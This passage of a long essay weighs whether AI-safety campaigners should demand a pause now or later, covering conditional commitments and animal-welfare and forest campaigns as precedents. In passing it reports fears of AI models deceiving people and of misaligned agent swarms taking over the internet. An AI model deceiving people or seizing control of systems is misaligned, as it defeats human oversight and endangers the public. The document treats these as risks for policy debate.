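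Research on negotiation offers similar, limited support. *First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) found that buyers and sellers who made the first offer tended to get a better price, because the offer pulled the final settlement towards it. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target or on its opponent's alternatives, as a developer with lawyers and lobbyists probably will. The participants also wanted to reach a deal, while an AI company may be content to have no agreement with campaigners.

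Groups can still help one another without sharing a negotiator. Researchers call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps or harms the moderates. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, was unpopular and declared that its direct action had failed. Yet Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the lab's researchers credit it with drawing much more attention to home insulation. More moderate organisations then made progress, and policy changed.

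The Insulate Britain case supports demanding a pause less than it first appears to, because the group used radical tactics to make a modest demand, insulating homes. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports online experiments with 2,772 people that tested radical tactics and radical agendas separately. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect. PauseAI combines a radical demand with mild tactics, and does not let its members break the law. The experiments give little reason to think that this combination makes moderate groups more popular.

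More radical tactics would also be risky. Rogers warns that violence can make a whole movement seem tainted. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist purportedly made a threat. Reports linked the activist to Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but they still had to answer for someone they couldn't control.

The hope of a partial concession, if anything, fits long timelines better than short ones, because campaigners need time to be refused, attract more support and negotiate for something smaller. Someone who believes that only one round remains, and that a small concession would be nearly worthless, should take little comfort from the chance of winning one.

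### Saying what they think is needed

Some advocates would ask for a pause even if it were bad tactics. If they believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, campaigning for a transparency report could mislead the public about how serious they think the danger is. Politicians might reasonably conclude that a report would deal with the danger. This argument holds on any timeline, but it depends on being fairly confident that a pause is necessary, so it has less force for people who think a pause might do more harm than good.

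Lifland's reply to Amodei shows how someone can support a compromise while being candid about its limits. Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and welcomes the waiting period as a good first step, but says these measures fall well short of what the AI Futures Project thinks the situation requires.

This kind of candour is hard to reconcile with the bargaining argument, because a negotiator who asks for a pause while privately hoping for audits is not saying plainly what is needed. Campaigners can make both arguments honestly only if they really want the pause and would accept less as an improvement. PauseAI comes close to this position, but it chose its demand partly for simplicity. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. They would switch to a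 better way of preventing catastrophe if somebody found one.

Honesty limits what campaigners may say they believe, but it does not determine which request they should make first. A group could state publicly that the world needs a treaty and, on the same day, ask one company for a 90-day waiting period.

### Refusal, missing detail and lost access

The obvious objection is that companies and governments will refuse. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Campaigners who win a disclosure demand have a promise to enforce, but they may have only a list of supporters if they demand a pause and fail.

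PauseAI replies that the list matters most. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group at its Brussels conference that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. On this view, policymakers refuse because voters have not given them a reason to act, and the belief that nobody can stop the race helps keep it going. PauseAI also expects that a single event could suddenly bring many more people into the movement, and that only existing groups will be able to use the opportunity.

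The groups are still small. PauseAI's largest protest, which the group describes as the largest on AI safety up to then, drew 300 people in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British group's protests has doubled about every seven months. If turnout grew from 300 at that rate, it would take nearly seven years to match the million who marched for the nuclear freeze. A sudden surge like the one in the early 1980s could shorten this, but nobody can schedule one. Irreplaceable held its first national walkout in many places, and may grow faster because it also recruits people worried about jobs, electricity bills and their children.

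That breadth makes it harder to answer another objection, that the demand lacks workable detail. "Freeze AI Now" does not specify whether companies would have to stop training models, doing research, releasing products or building data centres. MIRI and PauseAI have answered much of this with treaty terms, training limits and methods of inspection. Forsberg's example also suggests that a short demand can be specific, since hers named what the two governments would stop doing. But protesters at the October walkout wanted many things. At the State University of New York's Purchase campus, News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) found students worried about entry-level jobs and about classmates who could no longer write an essay. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Congress could respond with help for graduates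 or rules on water use, which might satisfy many of the protesters. That would be a real gain for them, but it would not slow AI.

The writer Anton Leicht fears this kind of drift, and thinks a popular movement would confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. He also worries that officials who associate AI safety with protesters they regard as cranks may stop listening to the experts who brief them. Those experts have influence to lose. They helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and the British government recruited leading researchers to test models at its AI Security Institute.

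Supporters of a mass movement answer that access alone has not secured these gains. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by the time Transformer was writing, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its act. Supporters also propose that PauseAI organise voters while other groups write policy and brief politicians. This works only if officials can tell the groups apart, and the lockdown at OpenAI suggests that one activist could easily make that difficult. Still, making a costly demand does not always prevent a group from reaching politicians. Da Rui and Fournes count MIRI, which asks for a worldwide halt, among the organisations that brief them.

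## The case for holding the costly demand until it can be won

Some people who expect that AI developers will have to accept costly limits would not demand them yet. They think when a campaign makes the demand matters more than what it has won before. On this view, a campaign could succeed without earlier victories if it asked when companies and governments were alarmed enough to agree, and could fail despite several if it asked too soon.

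### When extra time is worth most

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might develop, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a pause in AI development would be more useful and easier to win later. He had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, though he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He wanted to know what people would do during the pause. He argued that extra time helps most when AI is powerful and improving quickly, which he expected once AI could automate AI research. Having six months instead of two to make a system safe could then make an enormous difference. He also argued that politicians would be readier to act once they had clear evidence of what AI could do.

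He also worried that an early pause could prevent a later one. If only the companies most concerned about extinction stopped, the least concerned would gain on them. If only the United States paused training, other countries could use the time to build chip factories and data centres. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for six months has no lead left to give up when caution matters more. Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

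Much of this argument is about what happens if developers actually pause. A developer doesn't lose its lead by refusing campaigners' request for a pause. Shulman's case against asking is that it uses up political capital, the limited goodwill that advocates can draw on when they make requests. He argues that an early pause would infuriate people who want AI's benefits quickly and would add little safety. He would rather ask for more work on making AI safe, and for governments to gain the ability to supervise developers and limit dangerous corner-cutting.

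In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the past. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers would have had little to study, and he compares the attempt to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research.

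Amodei has a commercial interest in this timing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds every company would help the leader stay ahead, whereas a pause in 2023 would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, and Shulman had made much the same argument two years earlier. But Amodei's account of 2023 mainly considers what safety researchers could have learned. Governments could have used the time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate, none of which required more powerful models.

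The moment Shulman wanted to wait for may also have arrived. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Someone who thought a pause was premature in 2024 could therefore demand one now without changing their reasoning, though they would still have to decide whether they could win it.

### The danger of a clumsy slowdown

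Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular movement would confuse AI policy, expects governments to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has worked out how. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he predicts that further incidents, or news that AI is rapidly improving itself, will frighten politicians into asking for a clever way to slow it down. If nobody has one ready, they may close one or two laboratories or ban new models altogether.

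He would have three tools ready. Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that companies use for research. Safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before it continues, and speed limits cap how much progress it may make in a given time. Each has practical problems. Input limits, for example, are easy for companies to agree to and for regulators to measure, but companies can also game them.

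Leicht opposes a full pause, even a later one. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to one of his earlier posts, summarises his reasons. He thinks politicians would probably adopt a pause in only one country, and might leave out export controls or limits on how companies use their models internally. In the discussion below the reply, he adds that a pause would damage today's developers financially without ending the pursuit of advanced AI, which others might then continue less visibly. He would start with transparency rules and outside audits, then use narrow interventions to address any remaining risk.

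The reply asks what he would do if the audits showed that only a global pause was safe enough, and calls the "maybe pause later" position incoherent. The criticism is strongest against people who never say what would change their minds. Someone who names that evidence in advance and prepares to act on it has a coherent plan.

### What to do while waiting

Preparation begins with drafting a bill. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several ways for the US government to slow American developers. One would reward a company for showing that its systems are safe, to give it a reason to choose safer methods even if they were much less efficient. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose some form of pacing immediately, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A reader objected that no existing law allows this and Congress moves too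 slowly to pass one in time. If the reader is right, campaigners need a bill and sponsors before the crisis comes.

They also need a way to check compliance. Amodei makes embedded evaluators the first step of his plan because the evaluators could verify any later promise to slow down. Campaigners need allies too, and may find them more easily if they ask only for preparation, as the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. He attributes this support to the wording, which let people sign without agreeing that it was already time to slow down.

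Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement played down the danger. Asking the government to prepare also requires almost nothing of a developer, so the signatures don't show how many of these people, or their employers, would support using the tools.

Preparation matters because the danger may come soon after the first widely accepted warning. Suppose a warning comes 12 months before AI reaches a dangerous capability, drafting a constraint and building the means to check it takes nine months, and winning agreement takes another four. Campaigners who start at the warning finish a month late. If they have already done the drafting and building, the constraint can be in force eight months before the danger. These figures are invented, but Amodei's warning in September gave a similar timeframe. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking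 over the internet.

### Asking now for a cost that falls later

A conditional commitment lets campaigners make the costly demand early without requiring the company to meet it at once. The company promises to accept a constraint if a stated event occurs. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example in which the event, or "tripwire", is an AI model becoming able to guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer must release it only in ways that reliably prevent anyone from getting that help, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't yet do both, it must delay.

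Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about timelines could both accept such a promise. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $2 billion, and its executives see a 10% chance of reaching the tripwire in the next three years. To them, the promise has an expected cost of $200 million. Campaigners who put the chance at 70% think they have won something much more substantial, and this difference in forecasts makes it possible for the two sides to agree.

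They then have to decide how to tell when a model has reached the tripwire. Evaluators can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, so they use harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, simple tests of knowledge. A model that fails an easy test probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that passes might not be dangerous either. The commitment can allow for this by taking effect some way before the tripwire. Even so, the result may be unclear for a long time. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that more than nine months after Anthropic introduced stronger protections against this risk, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high.

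Other campaigners have asked laboratories to pause on condition that their rivals do too. The only demand in *Stop The AI Race Protest*, the event page for a march in San Francisco in March 2026, was that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each promise publicly to pause if every other major laboratory did the same. *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* records that Michael Trazzi asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for this promise during the 2025 hunger strike. The march's organisers say that Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he was open to the idea.

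This demand answers the developer's complaint that it would lose ground by stopping alone. But SFist (2026) observed that the condition would also require all the Chinese companies to agree. A chief executive could safely make the promise, expecting at least one company to refuse. Campaigners could make the promise harder to escape by naming the companies whose agreement would be enough.

The greatest weakness of a voluntary conditional commitment is that the company can rewrite it before the condition is met, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. The company can also avoid admitting that the condition has been met. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly measures, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic gave this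 incentive as one reason for the change.

Outsiders have little power to hold AI companies to their promises. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, quoting their past promises to stop and telling them that the moment had come (Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise he quoted. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but only Anthropic can say whether it has met that condition.

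Campaigners who want a conditional commitment therefore need to bargain over the threshold, who judges whether it has been met, and who may amend the promise. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would eventually turn such promises into rules, which would take the last two decisions away from the company. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for governments to make the promise to one another. A critic of that proposal asked whether it meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Outside enforcement can't remove that danger if the tests are late or wrong.

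### Whether anyone can choose the moment

Many pause advocates reply that nobody can time a demand this well. They expect an incident to help their cause mainly if people have already heard that a pause could prevent one. They also argue that the public and politicians need years to get used to an idea that first sounds extreme, so campaigners should repeat it long before they can win. Ezra Klein made a related point to 80,000 Hours in 2023, citing the theory of "punctuated equilibrium", in which policy barely moves for long periods and then changes suddenly. He said that ideas have to be on a shelf where other people can reach them.

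Some advocates also reject the idea that using influence depletes it. They cite research on American presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to bring more victories. This supports asking early for something winnable, but is much less relevant to asking for a pause and being refused. An actual early pause might still build momentum. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that if one laboratory stops, others will find it easier to do the same. But Shulman expected the less cautious companies to take advantage of a pause.

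Amodei (2026) thinks early demands have already done damage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. He presents this as an impression, and he runs a company that those demands would have stopped.

The July statement fits either account. It avoids the word "pause", perhaps because earlier campaigns had made it unpopular, but those campaigns may also have made "pacing" sound moderate. People discussing Karnofsky's post on Anthropic's policy also drew opposite lessons from the years since 2023. Karnofsky thought weak political support for slowing AI was an even stronger argument against demanding an immediate pause than against conditional promises. A critic thought governments had shown less interest in the conditional approach than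 in direct limits on AI. The effects of the two approaches are hard to separate because campaigners tried both at the same time, often in the same countries.

Researchers could get better evidence by following similar politicians before and after an incident, when campaigners had repeatedly asked only some of them for a pause. Those politicians should be less willing than the others to act after the incident if early demands spoil later ones, and more willing if repetition prepares people. Researchers could also trace the origins of rules adopted after a crisis. Rules that experts had drafted quietly would support preparing without a public campaign, while rules that campaigners had demanded for years would support the pause advocates. The researchers would have to include the many repeated demands that nobody adopted, or persistence would look more effective than it is. They could start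 with other industries, where disasters have also sped up campaigns, instead of waiting for another AI incident.

Shulman's claim about actual pauses needs a different test, and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could provide a small one. If rivals copy it and the companies then accept longer periods, the short wait will have made longer ones easier to adopt. If Anthropic loses ground and abandons the practice, Shulman's worry will look more justified.

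## How long each step took in campaigns for hens and chickens

Farm-animal campaigns are the best-documented case of campaigners following one demand with a costlier one. American animal groups first asked companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Once the largest buyers had agreed, the groups asked for better living conditions and slaughter methods for chickens raised for meat. Most figures on what companies then did come from the groups that ran the campaigns. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) counts cage-free hens, which provides a check on the egg campaign's results, but nobody publishes an equivalent count for meat chickens.

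### Ten years before the big buyers moved

Open Philanthropy dates the start of cage-free campaigning to about 2005. The Humane Society of the United States won pledges to use only cage-free eggs from a few willing companies, such as Unilever, and got Burger King and IHOP to promise that 2% to 5% of their eggs would be cage-free. Students persuaded universities to switch. In 2008 Californians voted to effectively ban battery cages, the small wire cages that then held nearly all American hens. The state later extended the rule to all eggs sold there from 2015.

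These small wins made the later ones easier. Egg producers had to create some cage-free capacity to supply Burger King and IHOP, and could then expand it. The campus campaigns trained activists who went on to lead the corporate ones. This is some of the better evidence for starting with modest demands. But this early work took a decade, and by the end of it cage-free pledges still covered less than 5% of American hens.

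Advocates spent part of that decade on a failed compromise. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, recall that the Humane Society had lost hope of getting the industry to give up cages. In 2011 it agreed with the egg producers' trade association to seek a federal law requiring larger cages instead. It stopped its ballot campaigns and turned its corporate campaigns mostly to pigs. Pork and beef producers lobbied against the bill because they feared the precedent, and the deal collapsed in 2014 without a law from Congress. During the pig campaigns, more than 60 food companies promised to phase out gestation crates, which Open Philanthropy thinks prepared them for the demand about hens.

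### From McDonald's to Walmart in seven months

Advocates resumed campaigning against battery cages in late 2014. The catering companies Aramark and Sodexo made major commitments in early 2015, and McDonald's followed in September. Taco Bell, Wendy's and other fast-food chains pledged in the months after that. *Cage free in the US*, a compilation of pledge dates, lists pledges from the grocers Target, Trader Joe's and Ahold in February 2016, Safeway, Kroger, Delhaize and Aldi in March, and Walmart in April. Walmart, the country's largest grocer, thus pledged only seven months after McDonald's, its best-known restaurant chain. By the end of 2016, companies that had pledged used the eggs of about 225 million hens, or roughly 70% of the non-organic flock.

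Part of Open Philanthropy's explanation is that the advocates worked through one sector at a time, starting with caterers and ending with grocers, so each company could see its direct competitors giving in. They often showed a company the campaign they had planned against it, and many companies agreed before it began. For the first time, most of the major groups had also settled on a single issue, so companies no longer faced several demands at once. According to Coefficient Giving, the four largest US food retailers had also raised their combined market share from 13% in 1990 to 33%, which left fewer companies to persuade.

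France went through a similar sequence. The Humane League had founded the Open Wing Alliance in 2016 to coordinate cage-free campaigns across countries. That September its negotiator, Aaron Ross, met executives of the supermarket group Carrefour, but they could not agree on a deadline. Open Philanthropy recounts that Carrefour agreed a few months later to go cage-free throughout France, and that each of the country's top five retailers followed in the months after. This is one of the few cases with rough dates for both an early meeting and the resulting pledge, although a French group, L214, had already built a relationship with Carrefour.

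Open Philanthropy funded much of the American campaign, so it had a reason to credit the campaigners, but it cautions that much or all of the success may have been inevitable once the early pledges were in place, which was before its funding began. Its first cage-free grant to The Humane League seems to date from February 2016, after many of the fast-food pledges and in the same month as Target's. The grants may have led grocers to pledge sooner, or persuaded some that would have held out, but nobody can observe what the grocers would have done without the grants.

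There is better evidence that campaigning in general produced the pledges. Faunalytics describes a 2018 analysis by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, which found that many large companies pledged right after a campaign targeted them, and that pledges stopped when campaigns paused. Faunalytics notes that such case studies can't prove cause and effect. If Open Philanthropy's caution is right, winning over the leading buyers was the hard part of moving the whole industry, and the campaigners spent their ten years on it.

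### Rebuilding the flock

Companies could make pledges quickly, but egg producers had to rehouse more than half the country's hens and had little commercial reason to hurry. Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* reports that CoBank, an agricultural lender, found that 229 major food companies made their pledges for 2025 just as egg prices were collapsing. Cage-free production then had to grow alongside a surplus of cheap conventional eggs.

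The cage-free share of the flock still grew steadily. Estimates for 2015 range from 6% to 13%. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* cites USDA economists' figures of 12.9% in 2017 and 24% at the end of 2021. USDA (2026) estimated that the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens, including organic ones, in June 2026. *Egg production showing increases for first half of 2026* (Strickland, 2026) gives the total flock laying eggs for eating as 312.9 million in February, so the cage-free share was about 48%. USDA's estimates come partly from the industry but don't depend on campaigners or companies' announcements.

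One researcher estimated that 75% of hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to keep their promises. By the middle of 2026, the cage-free share was a little under two-thirds of that target. The share has risen by between five and six percentage points a year since 2021, and at that rate it would reach 75% in 2031. Growth may well slow, because nearly all states with cage-free laws have put them into force and, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026), there are few good prospects for new laws.

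Those laws make it hard to tell how much the pledges achieved. USDA's economists expected bans on selling eggs from caged hens to cover nearly 25% of the US population by 2026. If people in those states eat as many eggs as other Americans, the bans alone could account for up to about half of today's cage-free flock. A study of 44 countries over 13 years, which Faunalytics summarises, linked each new corporate pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, after allowing for legislation. For 229 pledges, this would come to about eight points, a fifth of the American increase. The big American chains buy far more eggs than a typical company that pledges, so their pledges probably had a larger effect.

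Laws can be delayed too. In 2025 Arizona's governor postponed the state's ban by seven years, the same length of time Ahold Delhaize had postponed its pledge.

### Who kept the promise, and when

Some companies took much longer than others. McDonald's finished before its ten-year deadline. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reproduces The Humane League's list of food manufacturers that kept their pledges, which includes Danone (fully cage-free since 2020), Hain Celestial (since 2021), Hershey (since 2022) and Campbell's (since 2025). *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that 99% of Viking Cruises' eggs were cage-free a year after the company published its commitment. Apparently, a modest buyer can switch within about a year if it pledges after other companies' orders have created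 a supply.

The Humane League calculated that leading US restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their pledges. That average can include only companies that have finished, so it understates how long the change takes across the sector. Suppose half the companies in a sector took 6.57 years and the other half will take 12. The true average would be 9.3 years, but a researcher who checked after ten years would calculate 6.57 because only the faster half would have finished.

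Compliance rates need similar care, because the movement publishes several and each uses a different base:

- The Open Wing Alliance reported that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges due in 2024 or earlier. It counted pledges worldwide, as of July 2025.
- The 64% rate for pledges due in 2025 or earlier comes from Chicken Watch, a database of animal-welfare pledges. It is also a worldwide figure, as of February 2026.
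- Compassion in World Farming's EggTrack report follows 852 commitments by 602 businesses. Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* gives its latest result, that companies had fulfilled 48% of the 415 commitments due in 2025.

Chicken Watch's overall rate of 64% understates how steeply fulfillment fell, because it combines the 2025 pledges with earlier ones that companies had mostly kept. About 1,350 pledges worldwide were due by the end of 2023, and at least 1,000 more fell due in 2025. If companies fulfilled 93% of the earlier group, Chicken Watch's rate for pledges due by 2024, the overall rate implies they had fulfilled only about a quarter of those due in 2025. EggTrack's 48% is higher, perhaps because EggTrack concentrates on large and influential companies and came out later. Both rates are far below the 92% that advocates were celebrating the previous summer.

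All three rates count companies rather than hens, so a small restaurant group counts as much as Walmart. When Betts announced the Open Wing Alliance's result in *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a reader objected that it would overstate progress if the largest buyers were the least reliable. That may be the case in the United States, where supermarkets sell more than half the eggs. In March 2026, Vox listed Kroger, Publix and Walmart among those far behind. The same reader noticed that the Alliance had counted up to April in 2024 but up to July in 2025, which gave late companies three more months. Betts replied that a heavy workload had delayed the report and that the rate would have risen anyway.

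Counting only completed pledges also leaves out partial progress. EggTrack reports that the average company is 85% of the way to cage-free. That figure relies on companies' own reports, and companies that don't report may well be doing worse.

A shortage of barns was no longer the obstacle for many late companies. Kroger blamed slow demand, Target blamed prices, and US Foods blamed market forces such as bird flu. Bollard and Buckland, who work for a funder of the campaigns, answer that cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more per dozen to produce. They found that Target charged $1.70 more for them in Chicago. In neighbouring Michigan, where the law forbids selling eggs from caged hens, Target sold cage-free eggs at the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. In an industry survey, 49% of large egg producers expected no shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected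 only brief shortages.

A company can make the final interval very long by postponing its deadline. After Ahold Delhaize moved its deadline to 2032, advocates spent about a year protesting at its headquarters near Amsterdam and buying Super Bowl advertisements in New England. In March 2026 the company agreed to set targets for every two years and report its progress annually, but it kept the 2032 deadline. The Accountability Board, one of the groups involved, called this the strongest policy of any conventional American grocer. In June, The Humane League announced that it was stepping up a similar campaign against Harris Teeter, which Kroger owns (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026).

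Some companies have dropped or delayed their pledges. EggTrack found that 50 of the 852 pledges had disappeared, and that companies had postponed the deadlines of another 61 and deleted those of 29. Other companies have kept their promise only where it was easiest. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release based on companies' own reports, notes that Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but had reached 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023. Unilever now plans to drop its worldwide goal. Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing.

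### A costlier demand for meat chickens

The Better Chicken Commitment followed within about a year of the McDonald's pledge. It requires companies to give chickens more space and better housing, use slower-growing breeds, stun birds with gas instead of shackling them live for slaughter, and accept outside checks.

Breed is the hardest part. Conventional meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Slower-growing birds eat more before they reach slaughter weight and occupy the barn for longer, so a farm produces less meat. Faunalytics cites estimates that the full standard adds 6% to 22% to the cost of producing chicken, which is close to the percentage that producers give for cage-free eggs. But eggs are a minor ingredient for most restaurant chains, while a higher chicken price affects nearly everything KFC sells.

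Many companies still signed. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that more than 200 in North America had signed since 2016, and that many of their deadlines fell between 2024 and 2026. The Open Wing Alliance counted more than 600 commitments worldwide by 2024, compared with more than 2,500 for cage-free eggs. Companies generally gave themselves three to seven years to meet their commitments, less than most had allowed for eggs.

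By February 2026, according to Chicken Watch, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the commitments due in 2025 or earlier, and 76% of the companies with those deadlines had not publicly reported any progress. A commitment counts as fulfilled only when the company meets every requirement, so the 6% leaves out the partial improvements some companies have made. Poultry News reported that KFC, after admitting it would miss the deadline, still planned to give its birds more room while keeping conventional breeds. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2024 that more than 230 million chickens in Europe already lived under the full standard. But companies that don't report usually have poor results, and there is no independent census like USDA's to check the campaigners' count.

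More than 350 further commitments fall due in 2026, and they are unlikely to improve the record much. Ingredients Network's *Animal welfare standards remain a worry as chicken commitments wane* (2025) reported that Compassion in World Farming expected very few of 93 major European food companies to meet all the criteria on time. Campaign groups have since offered extensions to companies that are struggling. In the United States, the most recent public figures are from The National Provisioner's *ChickenTrack report highlights Better Chicken Commitment progress* (2024), which found that only 22% of signatories were publishing their progress.

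Companies have also begun to withdraw together. In February 2026 eight businesses behind 18 British restaurant chains, including KFC, Burger King, Nando's, Pizza Hut and Wagamama, withdrew and joined an industry body, the Sustainable Chicken Forum. The forum argues that slower-growing breeds produce more greenhouse gas (eFeedLink, 2026). The Humane League's British branch, in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, calls many of the forum's claims inaccurate, but concedes that progress on breed had been minimal even before the withdrawals. American companies had begun leaving earlier and more quietly. By 2023 the campaign group Mercy For Animals had counted 34 brands, including Starbucks, that had withdrawn or stopped reporting.

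The competitive pressure that had spread the egg pledges now encouraged chains to abandon the breed requirement. A chain that drops the requirement alone invites a campaign against it, as KFC did in 2024. When 18 chains drop it together, none looks unusually bad, and campaigners have to divide their efforts.

The Better Chicken Commitment can be met. The whole Dutch chicken industry has adopted a national standard that Faunalytics describes as stricter, apparently because farmers, processors and retailers cooperated. British and American companies have mostly not cooperated in this way.

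### What the egg victory did for meat chickens

Measured by pledges, the chicken campaign went faster than the egg campaign, as would be expected if winning one demand speeds up the next. After ten years of work on eggs, American advocates had pledges covering less than 5% of hens. Seven years after launching the chicken standard, they had signed up more than 200 North American companies. Some companies went further without being asked. Carrefour, for example, approached the advocates about moving quail, as well as hens, out of cages.

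The egg victory is only one possible reason for this. By 2016 the groups had far more money, an international alliance and experienced negotiators. Companies had also learned that they could sign a pledge and put off meeting it for years.

Companies have been slower, however, to fulfil their pledges on meat chickens than on eggs. If the companies that signed chicken pledges in 2018 had taken as long as the average restaurant chain that fulfilled its egg pledge, they would have finished by 2025, but hardly any did. Open Philanthropy reports that activists had hoped the years of work on eggs would speed up progress for meat chickens more than it has.

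The chicken campaign may have suffered from starting so soon after the egg campaign. Open Philanthropy credits part of the 2015–16 success to advocates' agreement on a single issue, and advocates gave up that advantage when they launched another demand in 2016. They have since had to press companies to meet overdue egg pledges while trying to enforce the chicken standard. But if they had waited for companies to fulfill the egg pledges, they would have started the chicken campaign around 2025 or later.

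Researchers can't tell from the available data how much the first victory helped, because there is only one pair of campaigns, largely the same groups ran both, and the second demand was harder than the first. Faunalytics has called for a shared database recording which companies advocates approached, when, which tactics they used and when each company pledged. Researchers could then check whether companies that had already accepted the egg demand agreed to the chicken standard sooner than similar companies that had not. They would need to allow for the possibility that some companies are more willing to agree to demands in general.

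### Which intervals took a decade

| Interval | US cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Demand to pledge | About ten years (2005–2015) to win over the leading buyers; other large chains followed within months | Unknown for individual companies; more than 200 North American pledges in the seven years after the 2016 launch |
| Pledge to deadline | Usually nine or ten years, ending in 2025 | Three to seven years, mostly ending between 2024 and 2026 |
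| Deadline to compliance | Negative for companies that finished early; seven years for Ahold Delhaize; no end in sight for those that withdrew | Unknown, since companies had fulfilled only 6% of pledges due by 2025 worldwide |
| Pledge to next demand | About a year or less after the main pledges | Too early to measure, as campaigners are still enforcing this one |

Two of these intervals took about a decade each, both in the egg campaign. The first ran from the start of sustained campaigning to the leading buyers' pledges, including the years spent on the failed compromise. The second was the time companies then gave themselves to meet their pledges. The two were consecutive, so the whole step has taken more than 20 years, and just over half of American hens still live in cages.

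Once the leading companies had made pledges, winning one from another large company took months. A willing company could comply in one to about seven years, depending on its size and on how many cage-free eggs were available when it started. The next demand came almost at once. Counting only pledges, campaigners took two steps within about a year of the McDonald's announcement. But after two decades, the United States is nearly halfway to giving birds the conditions promised in the first step, and after one decade, it has made very little progress on the second.

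## Why some forest and factory campaigns moved in weeks and others in years

Campaigns over forests and garment factories show that a step can take less time than it did for hens. Soy traders took less than four months to agree to stop buying from newly cleared Amazon land, and clothing brands accepted a binding safety contract within three weeks of a disaster. Both wins took longer, though, if measured from when campaigners began working on the problem.

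The palm oil campaign was slow. Environmental groups, growers and buyers set up the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in 2004 to certify plantations, but its early standard still let growers clear some kinds of forest. More than nine years later, in December 2013, Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, promised to stop buying from suppliers that cleared forest or peatland. It gave existing suppliers until the end of 2015 to comply, yet Greenpeace was still finding forest clearance among the big traders' suppliers in 2018.

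### Home Depot and old-growth wood

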